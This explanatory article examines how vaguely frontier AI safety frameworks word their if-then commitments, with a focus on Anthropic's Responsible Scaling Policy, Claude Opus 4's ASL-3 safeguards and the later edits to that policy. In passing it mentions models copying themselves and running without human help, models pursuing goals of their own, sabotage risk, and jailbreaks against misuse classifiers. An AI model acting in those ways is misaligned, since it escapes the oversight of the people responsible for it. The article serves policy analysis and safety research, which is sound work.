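# What AI companies say they will do when a model becomes dangerous, and how vague they are about it

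## What AI companies' safety frameworks promise, and where the wording is vague

A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR is a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The dangers that frameworks mention most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI research done by the models themselves, which could produce new models faster than anyone can prepare for them.

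In their frameworks, companies promise to take certain actions if a model turns out to have certain abilities, but none promises to stop building powerful models. Much of the value of these promises depends on how precisely each company describes the actions it will take.

### From test to decision

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place or will not proceed". X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the company must respond. Y is one or more safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring users, or protecting the model against theft.

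The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The model reaches the threshold if it can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The footnotes give rough figures for this. The person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent.

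Next the company has to find out whether its model can do this. Nobody can run the real experiment, since it would involve making and releasing dangerous weapons. Testers can ask volunteers to do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, some with the model's help and some without, but this takes a lot of time and money. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of biology and chemistry questions, and were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them would probably be a poor weapons adviser too, but the company learns much less from a good result, because the model may be dangerous or may just be good at answering questions. A company can therefore build in a buffer by responding when tests put a model near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

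In the Carnegie example, the developer must ensure that a determined user reliably fails to get weapons advice out of the released model, and that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the refusal training. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear.

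Somebody then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, treats this as a separate threshold from the capability threshold, so a model can have the dangerous ability and still be acceptable to train further or release once the safeguards are running. A company may argue for this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The company goes ahead if it finds the argument convincing and otherwise pauses, which can mean temporarily stopping training, internal use or release.

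The company judges its own product at every step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, there is no established way to check before release whether a developer was right to judge a model's risk acceptable.

### Where the idea came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the group published that September under its earlier name, ARC Evals, divides a good policy into five parts:

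- **Limits:** which observations about a model would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to go on scaling up
- **Protections:** which protective measures the company needs to contain the risk
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs promptly
- **Response:** whether the company is prepared to pause further capability improvements if a model goes past the limits and protections can't catch up quickly
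- **Accountability:** how the company makes sure that it keeps its commitments, that others can check, and that it doesn't change the policy in a rushed or opaque way

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September, a week before METR posted its proposal.

METR aimed the idea at both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups could accept a promise that requires little beyond testing until a model shows a dangerous ability. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation.

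On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces the agreement as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the second paragraph, the companies agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The strongest commitment is in the fourth paragraph, where the companies agree, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

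On its own, that sentence is hard to evade, and it covers training as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk is below them. A footnote adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should do this. In the sixth paragraph, the companies agree to assign roles and responsibilities but do not specify which roles. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. The Seoul commitments therefore outline a framework but leave nearly all of its wording to the companies.

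### Six places where the response can be vague

UK government guidance from 2023, quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), considers a threshold precise enough if "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. The guidance applies this test to thresholds, but it works just as well for the rest of what a company promises. Where the wording fails the test, the company has discretion to choose its response after a model has reached the threshold.

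An if-then commitment can be vague about six things: the trigger, the safeguard, the action, the timing, the decider and the escape clause. The invented examples in italics below give a vague and a precise version of each.

A safety framework can be vague about how sure the company must be before it responds, and about what counts as dangerous. *We will act when we have good reason to think a model is dangerous* leaves both open. *We will treat a model as over the threshold unless fewer than one novice in ten completes the test task with its help* settles both, and it requires the company to treat the model as dangerous when in doubt. That requirement matters because the Carnegie Endowment paper expects that tests will never fully rule out a dangerous capability. Testers may have prompted the model badly, or later improvements may bring out abilities that the tests missed. Two companies could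 therefore see identical results and do opposite things, if one has promised to act on proof of danger and the other has promised to act unless it can rule danger out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The ability itself can be just as hard to define. Pistillo cites a complaint that OpenAI's first framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable observers could interpret differently.

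**The safeguard.** A company could meet a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" with a serious security programme or a line in the terms of service. A more specific promise would be not to release the model until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get past the misuse filter and failed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies tend to commit to developing safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, so an outsider can't judge the plan until the danger has arrived. There is a decent argument for waiting, though. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that many of the tests and safeguards in development in 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and a company that had promised a particular filter might have to run a useless one. A company could instead specify the result and leave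 the method open, as the paper does when it asks that a determined user "reliably fail", but it would still need to define "reliably" with a number, or at least a test.

A promise to pause is vague unless it specifies which activities will stop. A company that writes "We will pause until the risk is under control" could keep its promise by delaying a product launch for a week while training went on and thousands of employees used the model. A more precise promise would be "We will stop training the model and keep it from customers; only the safety team may run it", which covers training, release and internal use separately. The distinction matters because restricting each activity addresses different risks. In METR's original bioweapons example, a developer that can't prevent misuse has to withhold the model from users, including its own staff. A developer that can't protect the weights has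 to secure them as far as it can and avoid developing further models with the same ability until its security improves. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks of December 2025, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks include both, and Cohere's includes neither. Even a framework that mentions stopping may not oblige the company to stop. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development.

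A safeguard is of little use if it arrives after the model has leaked. The promise *We will strengthen security as capabilities advance* includes no date or event that would set a deadline. *The new security measures will be running before anyone outside the test team can use the model* ties the safeguard to something an outsider could check. For theft, a deadline set at release is too late, because a thief can take the weights of a model that the company has never released. A company that tests only before release may also discover a dangerous ability months after the model acquired it. The Frontier Model Forum sees the if-then structure as a way to avoid both late protection and spending on safeguards before any model needs them, but a framework with a loose deadline loses part of that advantage.

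**The decider.** Words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" in a framework depend on someone's judgment, so it matters whose. *The decision will go through our internal review process* doesn't identify that person. A more useful wording would be *The head of safety decides in writing, and only a vote of the board can overrule her*, which makes clear who is responsible and makes it possible to check afterwards whether the company followed its own procedure. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This seems the easiest of the six problems to fix, since any company can write down who decides, even though nobody knows how to measure the risk from a model that doesn't exist yet.

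**The escape clause.** Some frameworks contain wording that lets the company relax its own requirements, usually because a competitor has gone ahead without them. Vague: *We may adjust these commitments in light of developments in the industry.* Precise: *We may drop a safeguard only if a competitor has released an equally capable model without it, and we will announce this before we do so.*

Proposals for safety frameworks included escape clauses from the start. METR worried in 2023 that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could leave everyone worse off. It suggested that a developer might continue scaling if it believed the risks from others' scaling were "unacceptably high" and had exhausted its other options, including pressing for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the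 clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The disclosure requirement is strict, but the condition for using the clause is much looser, because the developer judges for itself when the risks from a rival's scaling have become unacceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum says a company can measure acceptable risk against a fixed point, such as the world of 2023, or against whatever is already available. The fixed standard is clear, but a company may be unable to keep to it if competitors don't. The moving standard can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Each new model adds only a little to the existing danger, the next company measures from the new level, and the small increases compound. A precise escape clause doesn't prevent this, but it lets outsiders see each step.

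### Vague is not the same as weak

A company could promise to email the board within 24 hours if a model crosses the threshold. Any two observers with access to the emails would agree on whether the company had kept that promise, so the commitment is precise, but it does almost nothing about the danger. A company that has promised only "appropriate safeguards" may still interpret the phrase strictly, delay a release for months and spend heavily on security.

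Checking a framework against a list of required elements can mislead. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the paragraphs of the Seoul commitments but says this kind of check misses where the thresholds are set and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The post calls both "absolutely crucial" but hard to evaluate or to set commitments about, and adds that people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework.

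Precise wording makes it easier to notice that a promise is weak and to prove that it was broken. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Stelling and colleagues give the penalty as up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A violation of "within 24 hours" would be much easier to prove than a violation of "as appropriate", so the law that makes frameworks binding may also give companies a reason to write them loosely. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI counters this incentive in one respect, since companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers.

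## How vague wording could cause unnecessary pauses or ignored warnings

When a policy is vague, whoever applies it to a test result has to decide what it requires. The company may then pause work on a model that isn't dangerous because that person is cautious, or release a dangerous one because they have a launch in two weeks.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the company's own security standard required. Its policy sorted safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 was the tier for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he reports that some staff thought ASL-3 security meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights should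 be unable to steal them, while others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time the company had, and thinks Anthropic probably meets the looser one even without some of the controls it built. Employees could therefore have disagreed about whether the company needed to wait or had nearly finished the work.

### How an unnecessary pause could come about

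Suppose a company promises to hold back any model unless it can rule out a dangerous ability, but gives no figure for how sure it must be. The model does well on question sets that test for the ability, so the company pays for a laboratory trial with volunteers. The model helps them somewhat, but the company never wrote down how much help is too much, so it could keep testing without ever getting a result that allows the release.

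An undefined standard for safeguards can have the same effect. For example, a company might accept that its model is dangerous and build a misuse filter, which outside testers get past after forty hours. If the company promised only "sufficient" protection, its safety team can't show that forty hours is enough.

This kind of doubt can last for months. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky, who calls this the "grey zone". If Anthropic had promised to withhold the model until the doubt was gone, instead of adding safeguards, it would still have been withholding the model then.

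Whether a pause is unnecessary also depends on what other companies do. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes two laboratories with similar models and different metrics, where one pauses deployment and the other decides that its model is safe to release. The pause then doesn't keep the dangerous ability from anyone, because people can get it from the other laboratory's model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, which makes such a mismatch more plausible. Companies also have no agreed standard to copy. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

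A needless pause may also make the next warning easier to dismiss. METR wrote in 2023 that it did not want evaluations that "constantly sound false alarms", but that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoided this and still caught early warning signs. Karnofsky expects that if one company alone slowed down in the grey zone, most people would see it as crying wolf.

METR was worried about immature tests, and Karnofsky objects to promises that are too rigid, but neither blames vague wording. The claim that vague wording could cause an unnecessary pause is mostly an inference. A fair objection is that a company that wants to proceed can interpret a vague clause as allowing it to. Vague wording would therefore cause an unnecessary pause only if a cautious person were in charge or an outsider would punish the company for such a generous reading.

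### How a warning could get ignored

Suppose a tester finds something alarming two weeks before a launch. If the company has written down a result that stops the release, she only has to show that the result occurred. If it has written that it "may consider" delaying, she has to persuade her managers to delay, with incomplete evidence and little time. They can say how long the delay would last and how much it would cost, but she can only estimate the probability of harm, and her colleagues dispute her estimate.

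The problem is worse if the company has named nobody to decide. An employee's warning can go from the safety team to the product team to the lawyers and back, and the launch can go ahead because nobody stopped it. Afterwards, the employee can't show that anyone broke a rule. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders can't either.

The pressure can also affect the earlier decision about whether a test result crosses the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because the required response was so burdensome. A vague trigger makes it easier to act on that incentive, so combining one with a strict response may make a company more likely to ignore a warning.

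The evidence for this is indirect. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, says only that speed might take priority over safety concerns without such processes and commitments. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and did worst on protecting model weights. The study shows that companies fell short of their promises, but not that vague wording was the reason.

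Better evidence comes from a case in which staff had a written goal to cite. Anthropic wanted its models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, when users asked about chemical and biological weapons. The work needed many departments with different priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the level of protection it did without the written goal and a named Responsible Scaling Officer, whom colleagues brought into the relevant decisions. This is an insider's account, but it suggests that a clear goal and a known decision-maker matter even when the wording is not exact.

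Critics raise the risk of ignored warnings more often than anyone raises the risk of unnecessary pauses, but they usually support it with arguments rather than documented cases. Outsiders seldom hear about it when managers overrule a warning, so the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that this rarely happens.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test flags 80 percent of models that have the ability and 10 percent of those that don't. The company has promised to halt the release if it "cannot rule out" the ability.

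Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the dangerous ability. The test would flag 160 of them and miss 40. Of the 800 without the ability, it would flag 80 and clear 720. So 40 of the 760 models that test negative would have the ability, a chance of about 5.3 percent. Of the 240 that test positive, 160 would have it, or two in three.

If "cannot rule out" means a chance above 5 percent that the model is dangerous, even a clean test result is not enough to permit release. The company therefore halts every release, needlessly in 80 percent of cases. If the phrase means a chance above 10 percent, the company halts only after a positive test. Needless halts drop to 8 percent of cases, but the company releases a dangerous model in 4 percent.

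If the company weakens its response by writing that it "may consider" a halt after a positive test, and staff get a halt only half the time, 80 of the 160 dangerous models that the test caught are released anyway. Adding the 40 that the test missed brings the total to 120, so failures to act on a real capability rise from 4 percent to 12 percent.

| What the company does | Needless halts per 1,000 models | Dangerous models released per 1,000 |
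|---|---|---|
| Halts if the chance is above 5 percent | 800 | 0 |
| Halts if the chance is above 10 percent | 80 | 40 |
| Halts half the time after a positive test | 40 | 120 |

Nobody has to act in bad faith for any of this. Five percent and ten percent are both defensible readings of the same phrase.

"Needless" here means only that the model turned out to lack the ability. Moving from the 10 percent reading to the 5 percent one prevents 40 dangerous releases but causes 720 more needless halts, or 18 for each release prevented. If the danger is a pandemic and each halt lasts three weeks, the extra halts might be well worth it, but if each lasts a year, the company will probably soon drop the rule.

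Writing down the number would help less than it seems to. If the company had started from a 19 percent chance instead of 20, a clean test would have lowered that to just under 5 percent, and the release could have gone ahead under the strict reading. The starting figure is a guess, so whoever makes it still has a lot of discretion. A rule for gathering more evidence would be more robust. A second clean test with the same error rates would bring the chance down to about 1.2 percent if its errors were unrelated to the first test's, though two tests by the same team would probably miss some of the same problems.

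### The 2023 debate

People in AI safety argued about much of this in the autumn of 2023, just after METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy came out. Some wanted an immediate pause in AI development and suspected that safety frameworks were a way of avoiding one.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, argued that frameworks were the better way to achieve a pause. He wrote that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to get that condition into the frameworks. Companies would also find it easier to commit to giving up future profits than present ones. Because nobody knew which test could show that a model capable of taking control from humans was safe, he wanted each framework to leave an "explicitly empty hole" there for later research to fill. In his scenario, companies that reached such models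 before the research was ready could not scale further, even though the frameworks had not specified the test.

One reply was that a company that pauses development "until" it believes things are safe still faces the competitive pressure that made it scale, so an outside body should decide when the pause ends.

Hubinger also disagreed with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, about whether Anthropic's text contained a real pause at all, though both men knew the document well. Hubinger pointed to the sentence committing the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Habryka answered that the security procedures were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never stop it from continuing when it wanted to. Hubinger conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause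 scaling, but said Anthropic would still have to wait if a model reached the next level before the security procedures were in place.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Paul Christiano, 2023) defended frameworks but asked for more precision. METR credits Christiano with much of the thinking behind its proposal. He wrote that "a vague promise to improve safety at some unspecified future time isn't enough", and that a good policy states the specific conditions that would require a pause in further development. He praised Anthropic for naming test results that would trigger ASL-3, though he called the tests extremely rough. Where the company could not yet define the next level, he wanted it to describe how it would decide whether its safeguards were adequate. He also preferred independent oversight to approval by the company's own board.

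Christiano thought that very good policies, backed by regulation and international coordination, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A sceptical reader doubted that anyone could reliably tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Christiano replied that this wasn't necessary as long as the standards identified more than 90 percent of unsafe systems. The sceptic thought 90 percent was too low, and said a higher figure would mean a longer pause. This is the same trade-off as in the table above, but for the whole industry.

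The harshest critic was Siméon Campos, who then worked on AI standards. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), he argued that companies had defined their risk thresholds too vaguely and had not quantified the risk. Without numbers, he argued, nobody could show that a commitment was false, and a company could change its standard later. He compared this with nuclear power, where the US regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. He wanted experts and forecasters to estimate risks such as the yearly chance that a particular state would steal an ASL-3 model, and to publish the results. He also criticized the escape clause, calling it a "white knight clause" that "kills commitments".

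Campos and the defenders disagreed most deeply about how to respond to uncertainty. He wrote that in risk management, saying "we don't know" is a failure, and that the less anyone understands a system, the harder it is to claim that it is safe. A company that followed this principle would pause very often, and many of the models it paused over would turn out to be harmless. Campos would not call those pauses unnecessary, because he thinks a company should not proceed without understanding its model. People who think the dangers are remote, or who expect a rival to continue anyway, would consider the same pauses wasteful.

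Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Campos that Anthropic's policy was underspecified but was less critical of the company. He thought the policy was a real document whose words had meaning, whereas OpenAI's statement at the time committed the company to nothing. He wanted numbers in place of words like "unlikely", and said he was judging the policy as if he did not trust Anthropic, because other companies might copy it and would be under great pressure when they applied it. He thought it set firm conditions for delaying deployment but no binding ones for pausing training.

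He also noticed that Anthropic could respond to a triggered test by deciding the test was overly conservative and writing a new one. He worried that this would make an alarm too easy to dismiss. But he also recognized that if nobody can cancel a false alarm, people will try to avoid setting off the alarm at all.

Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, said he would choose a global pause if it were up to him, but he worried about a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others, or a ban might cover large training runs but not better algorithms or more hardware. Loopholes could mean that only people worried about the risks followed the rules. He thought, with little confidence, that a moratorium in US law on training beyond the current frontier would probably be good, even without limits on hardware, and that one based on executive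 orders with patchy enforcement would be bad. Like METR, he valued frameworks as a compromise.

Campos replied that this was a compromise only with people less alarmed than Karnofsky, not with those more alarmed. Another critic objected that agreeing on conditions for a pause achieves nothing unless those conditions change what companies do. This critic took Anthropic to have promised to plan ahead a little, take the precautions it thought sensible and pause when it thought that was a good idea.

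Defenders often answered such complaints by saying that these were first versions. Campos asked for evidence of any industry that had strengthened weak standards within five years without accidents forcing it to. Karnofsky replied that individual companies often revise their policies faster than whole industries do. Anthropic revised its policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. Karnofsky led that change because he had come to think that strict commitments distort a company's judgement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments, including the commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

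## Anthropic, 2023–2025: safeguards switched on in doubt, and a next level left undefined

Hubinger and Habryka were arguing about a promise that Anthropic had not yet had to keep. In May 2025 the company wanted to release Claude Opus 4 but could not show that the model was too weak to help someone make a biological weapon. By then Anthropic had revised its policy three times.

### The levels

Anthropic modelled the ASL system loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) put chess programs and the language models of 2018 at ASL-1, which required no safeguards, and its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone misusing it to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, compared with what people could do using search engines and textbooks. It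 would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level above ASL-1 required certain security measures before Anthropic could train or store a model, and further measures before anyone, including its own staff, could use it.

Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the self-copying ability. It planned to give models tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to poorly secured machines, and to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries. A model that passed half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. This was some of the most precise wording in the policy, and it lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model with these abilities wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation.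 Under the old wording, the company might have paused over a model it no longer considered dangerous.

The biological threshold was always less exact. In the May 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly" help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic compares this with what the same people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023. It admits in a footnote that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps an unpublished list of particular abilities that would worry it.

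### If the safeguards were not ready

The sentence Hubinger pointed to in the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

The steps behind the promise were fairly specific. If a model triggered a test and the security measures weren't in place, Anthropic would stop training and study it. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and built the security for it. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

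Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It planned to design the tests to trigger when a model was still at least a sixfold increase away from the danger threshold, so that a model could overshoot the trigger point by a factor of four and still be below the threshold. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

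The October 2024 version also added a step before the pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that give "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3 but are quicker to set up, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that fails, Anthropic withdraws the model from use, or deletes the weights if the problem is security. For new models that are at least as capable, Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Training can resume once that standard is in place, even if the misuse filters aren't ready.

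The May 2025 version repeats all of this, including the forecast that "stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary".

Some of the later changes made the policy clearer or stricter. The "and/or" in the 2023 version left open whether training or release would stop, while later versions deal with use, storage and training separately. In 2023 a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it failed a test. From October 2024, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and if it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. But two people decide whether the case is good enough, whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether interim measures will do. They must tell the board before they go ahead with a release, but they don't need its approval. When the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic follows the judgement of one of these two people.

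### Opus 4

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be safely below the biological threshold, but noticed that the model had improved at tasks used as proxies for weapons work. The company decided to build the ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks and did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

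Most of this shows that Opus 4 was better than earlier models, not that it was dangerous. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, went further in an interview with TIME. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) quotes him as saying that, according to the company's modelling, it might be possible to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

Under its own rule, Anthropic was obliged to switch the safeguards on, since it could not rule the ability out. But in the announcement it said that it had acted "proactively" and that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", as if it had a choice. The safeguards are the same either way. Whether Anthropic was obliged to use them matters for judging if it had kept its promises on a given day, because a company under an obligation has to meet the whole standard as soon as the obligation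 begins.

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what users type and what Opus 4 writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably and repeatedly, because someone building a weapon would need help over a long period. Anthropic did not try to block single facts such as the formula for sarin. It also searched stored conversations for attacks that the classifiers had missed, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and planned to fix weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

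In 2023 Anthropic expected these defences to withstand world-class experts who spent at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help. Later versions of its policy require that attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" such help. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it is not setting a number of hours or a pass mark, because the right mark depends on how quickly it can spot and fix a jailbreak. That seems fair, but it left Anthropic to judge its own result. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found ways to fix them and considered the standard met.

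Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Anyone who wanted access to the weights now needed a second person's approval, and staff computers would run only approved software. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that stealing such large files would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic did put a number on one requirement, expecting that 5 to 10 percent of its employees would need to work on security or related jobs. The figure in May 2025 was 5.2 percent.

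### A security standard edited eight days before the release

On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the policy. The only change it listed was about employees who might steal the weights.

In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised protection against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the new version, it protects against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider regardless of skill and falls outside the standard.

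The October 2024 wording supported the stricter reading in the staff disagreement that Karnofsky described, because a skilled colleague with authorised access need not be working for a foreign state. The May 2025 wording clearly favours the looser reading. The edit could therefore be the kind of clarification Anthropic promises in the policy when the text turns out to be ambiguous, or it could have weakened a standard that the company was about to miss.

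Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights. One critic replied that nobody outside knew how small that number was, because the policy doesn't explain what "systems that process model weights" are. Criminals also often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't protect its weights from insiders may not be able to protect them from hackers either. Other groups might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then let it spread.

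The critic also asked whether Anthropic had breached its policy before the edit. If before 14 May the company could no longer rule out the threshold, the older standard applied until that day. Anthropic might have met that standard with temporary measures, or decided only after the edit that it couldn't rule out the threshold. The announcement dates the decision only to "the lead up to" the release, so it doesn't show whether there was a breach. A breach of a few days would have done little harm in itself, and the greater concern is that an outsider can't find out whether there was one.

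### ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic didn't define the higher levels, because it expected early definitions to age badly. It committed instead to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere it specified that it would describe ASL-4 abilities and have tests for their warning signs before it trained a model past the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered. It guessed that security at that level would have to make theft prohibitively expensive even for a state, and would probably take "multiple years of advance planning", in which case a company that waited until a model reached ASL-4 would be years too late.

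In March 2025, two months before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic published three higher thresholds and dropped its commitment to define each level's tests one level in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities don't emerge in clear groups, so it was better to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. The policy in force when Opus 4 was released set out the three thresholds as follows, where "AI R&D" means AI research and development done by the model itself.

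| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team | ASL-4 safeguards, with details to come "in a future update" |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
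| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress so that two average years' worth happens in one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic had defined the abilities, at least in words, but not the safeguards. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it, a much later deadline than the one it set in 2023.

Lovely initially reported that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated, and after he published the article, Anthropic pointed him to the new thresholds. Lovely accepted this but noted that the promised tests for warning signs were still missing. He also complained that the company's web page of past versions didn't clearly flag the change, though the changelog at the back of the policy does record it. Anthropic had withdrawn the promise before it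 released the first model the promise would have covered, but Lovely objects that a commitment isn't worth much if the company can do that.

Anthropic was inconsistent even about the level's name. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) refers to an "ASL-4 AI R&D capability threshold", although the policy of May 2025 requires only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4.

The most mathematical threshold is also imprecise. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2-fold growth from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training. The threshold is two years of that growth in one year, which would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, and which the company rounds to about 1,000. But Anthropic calls the 3-fold figure an informal estimate. If the true figure were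 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

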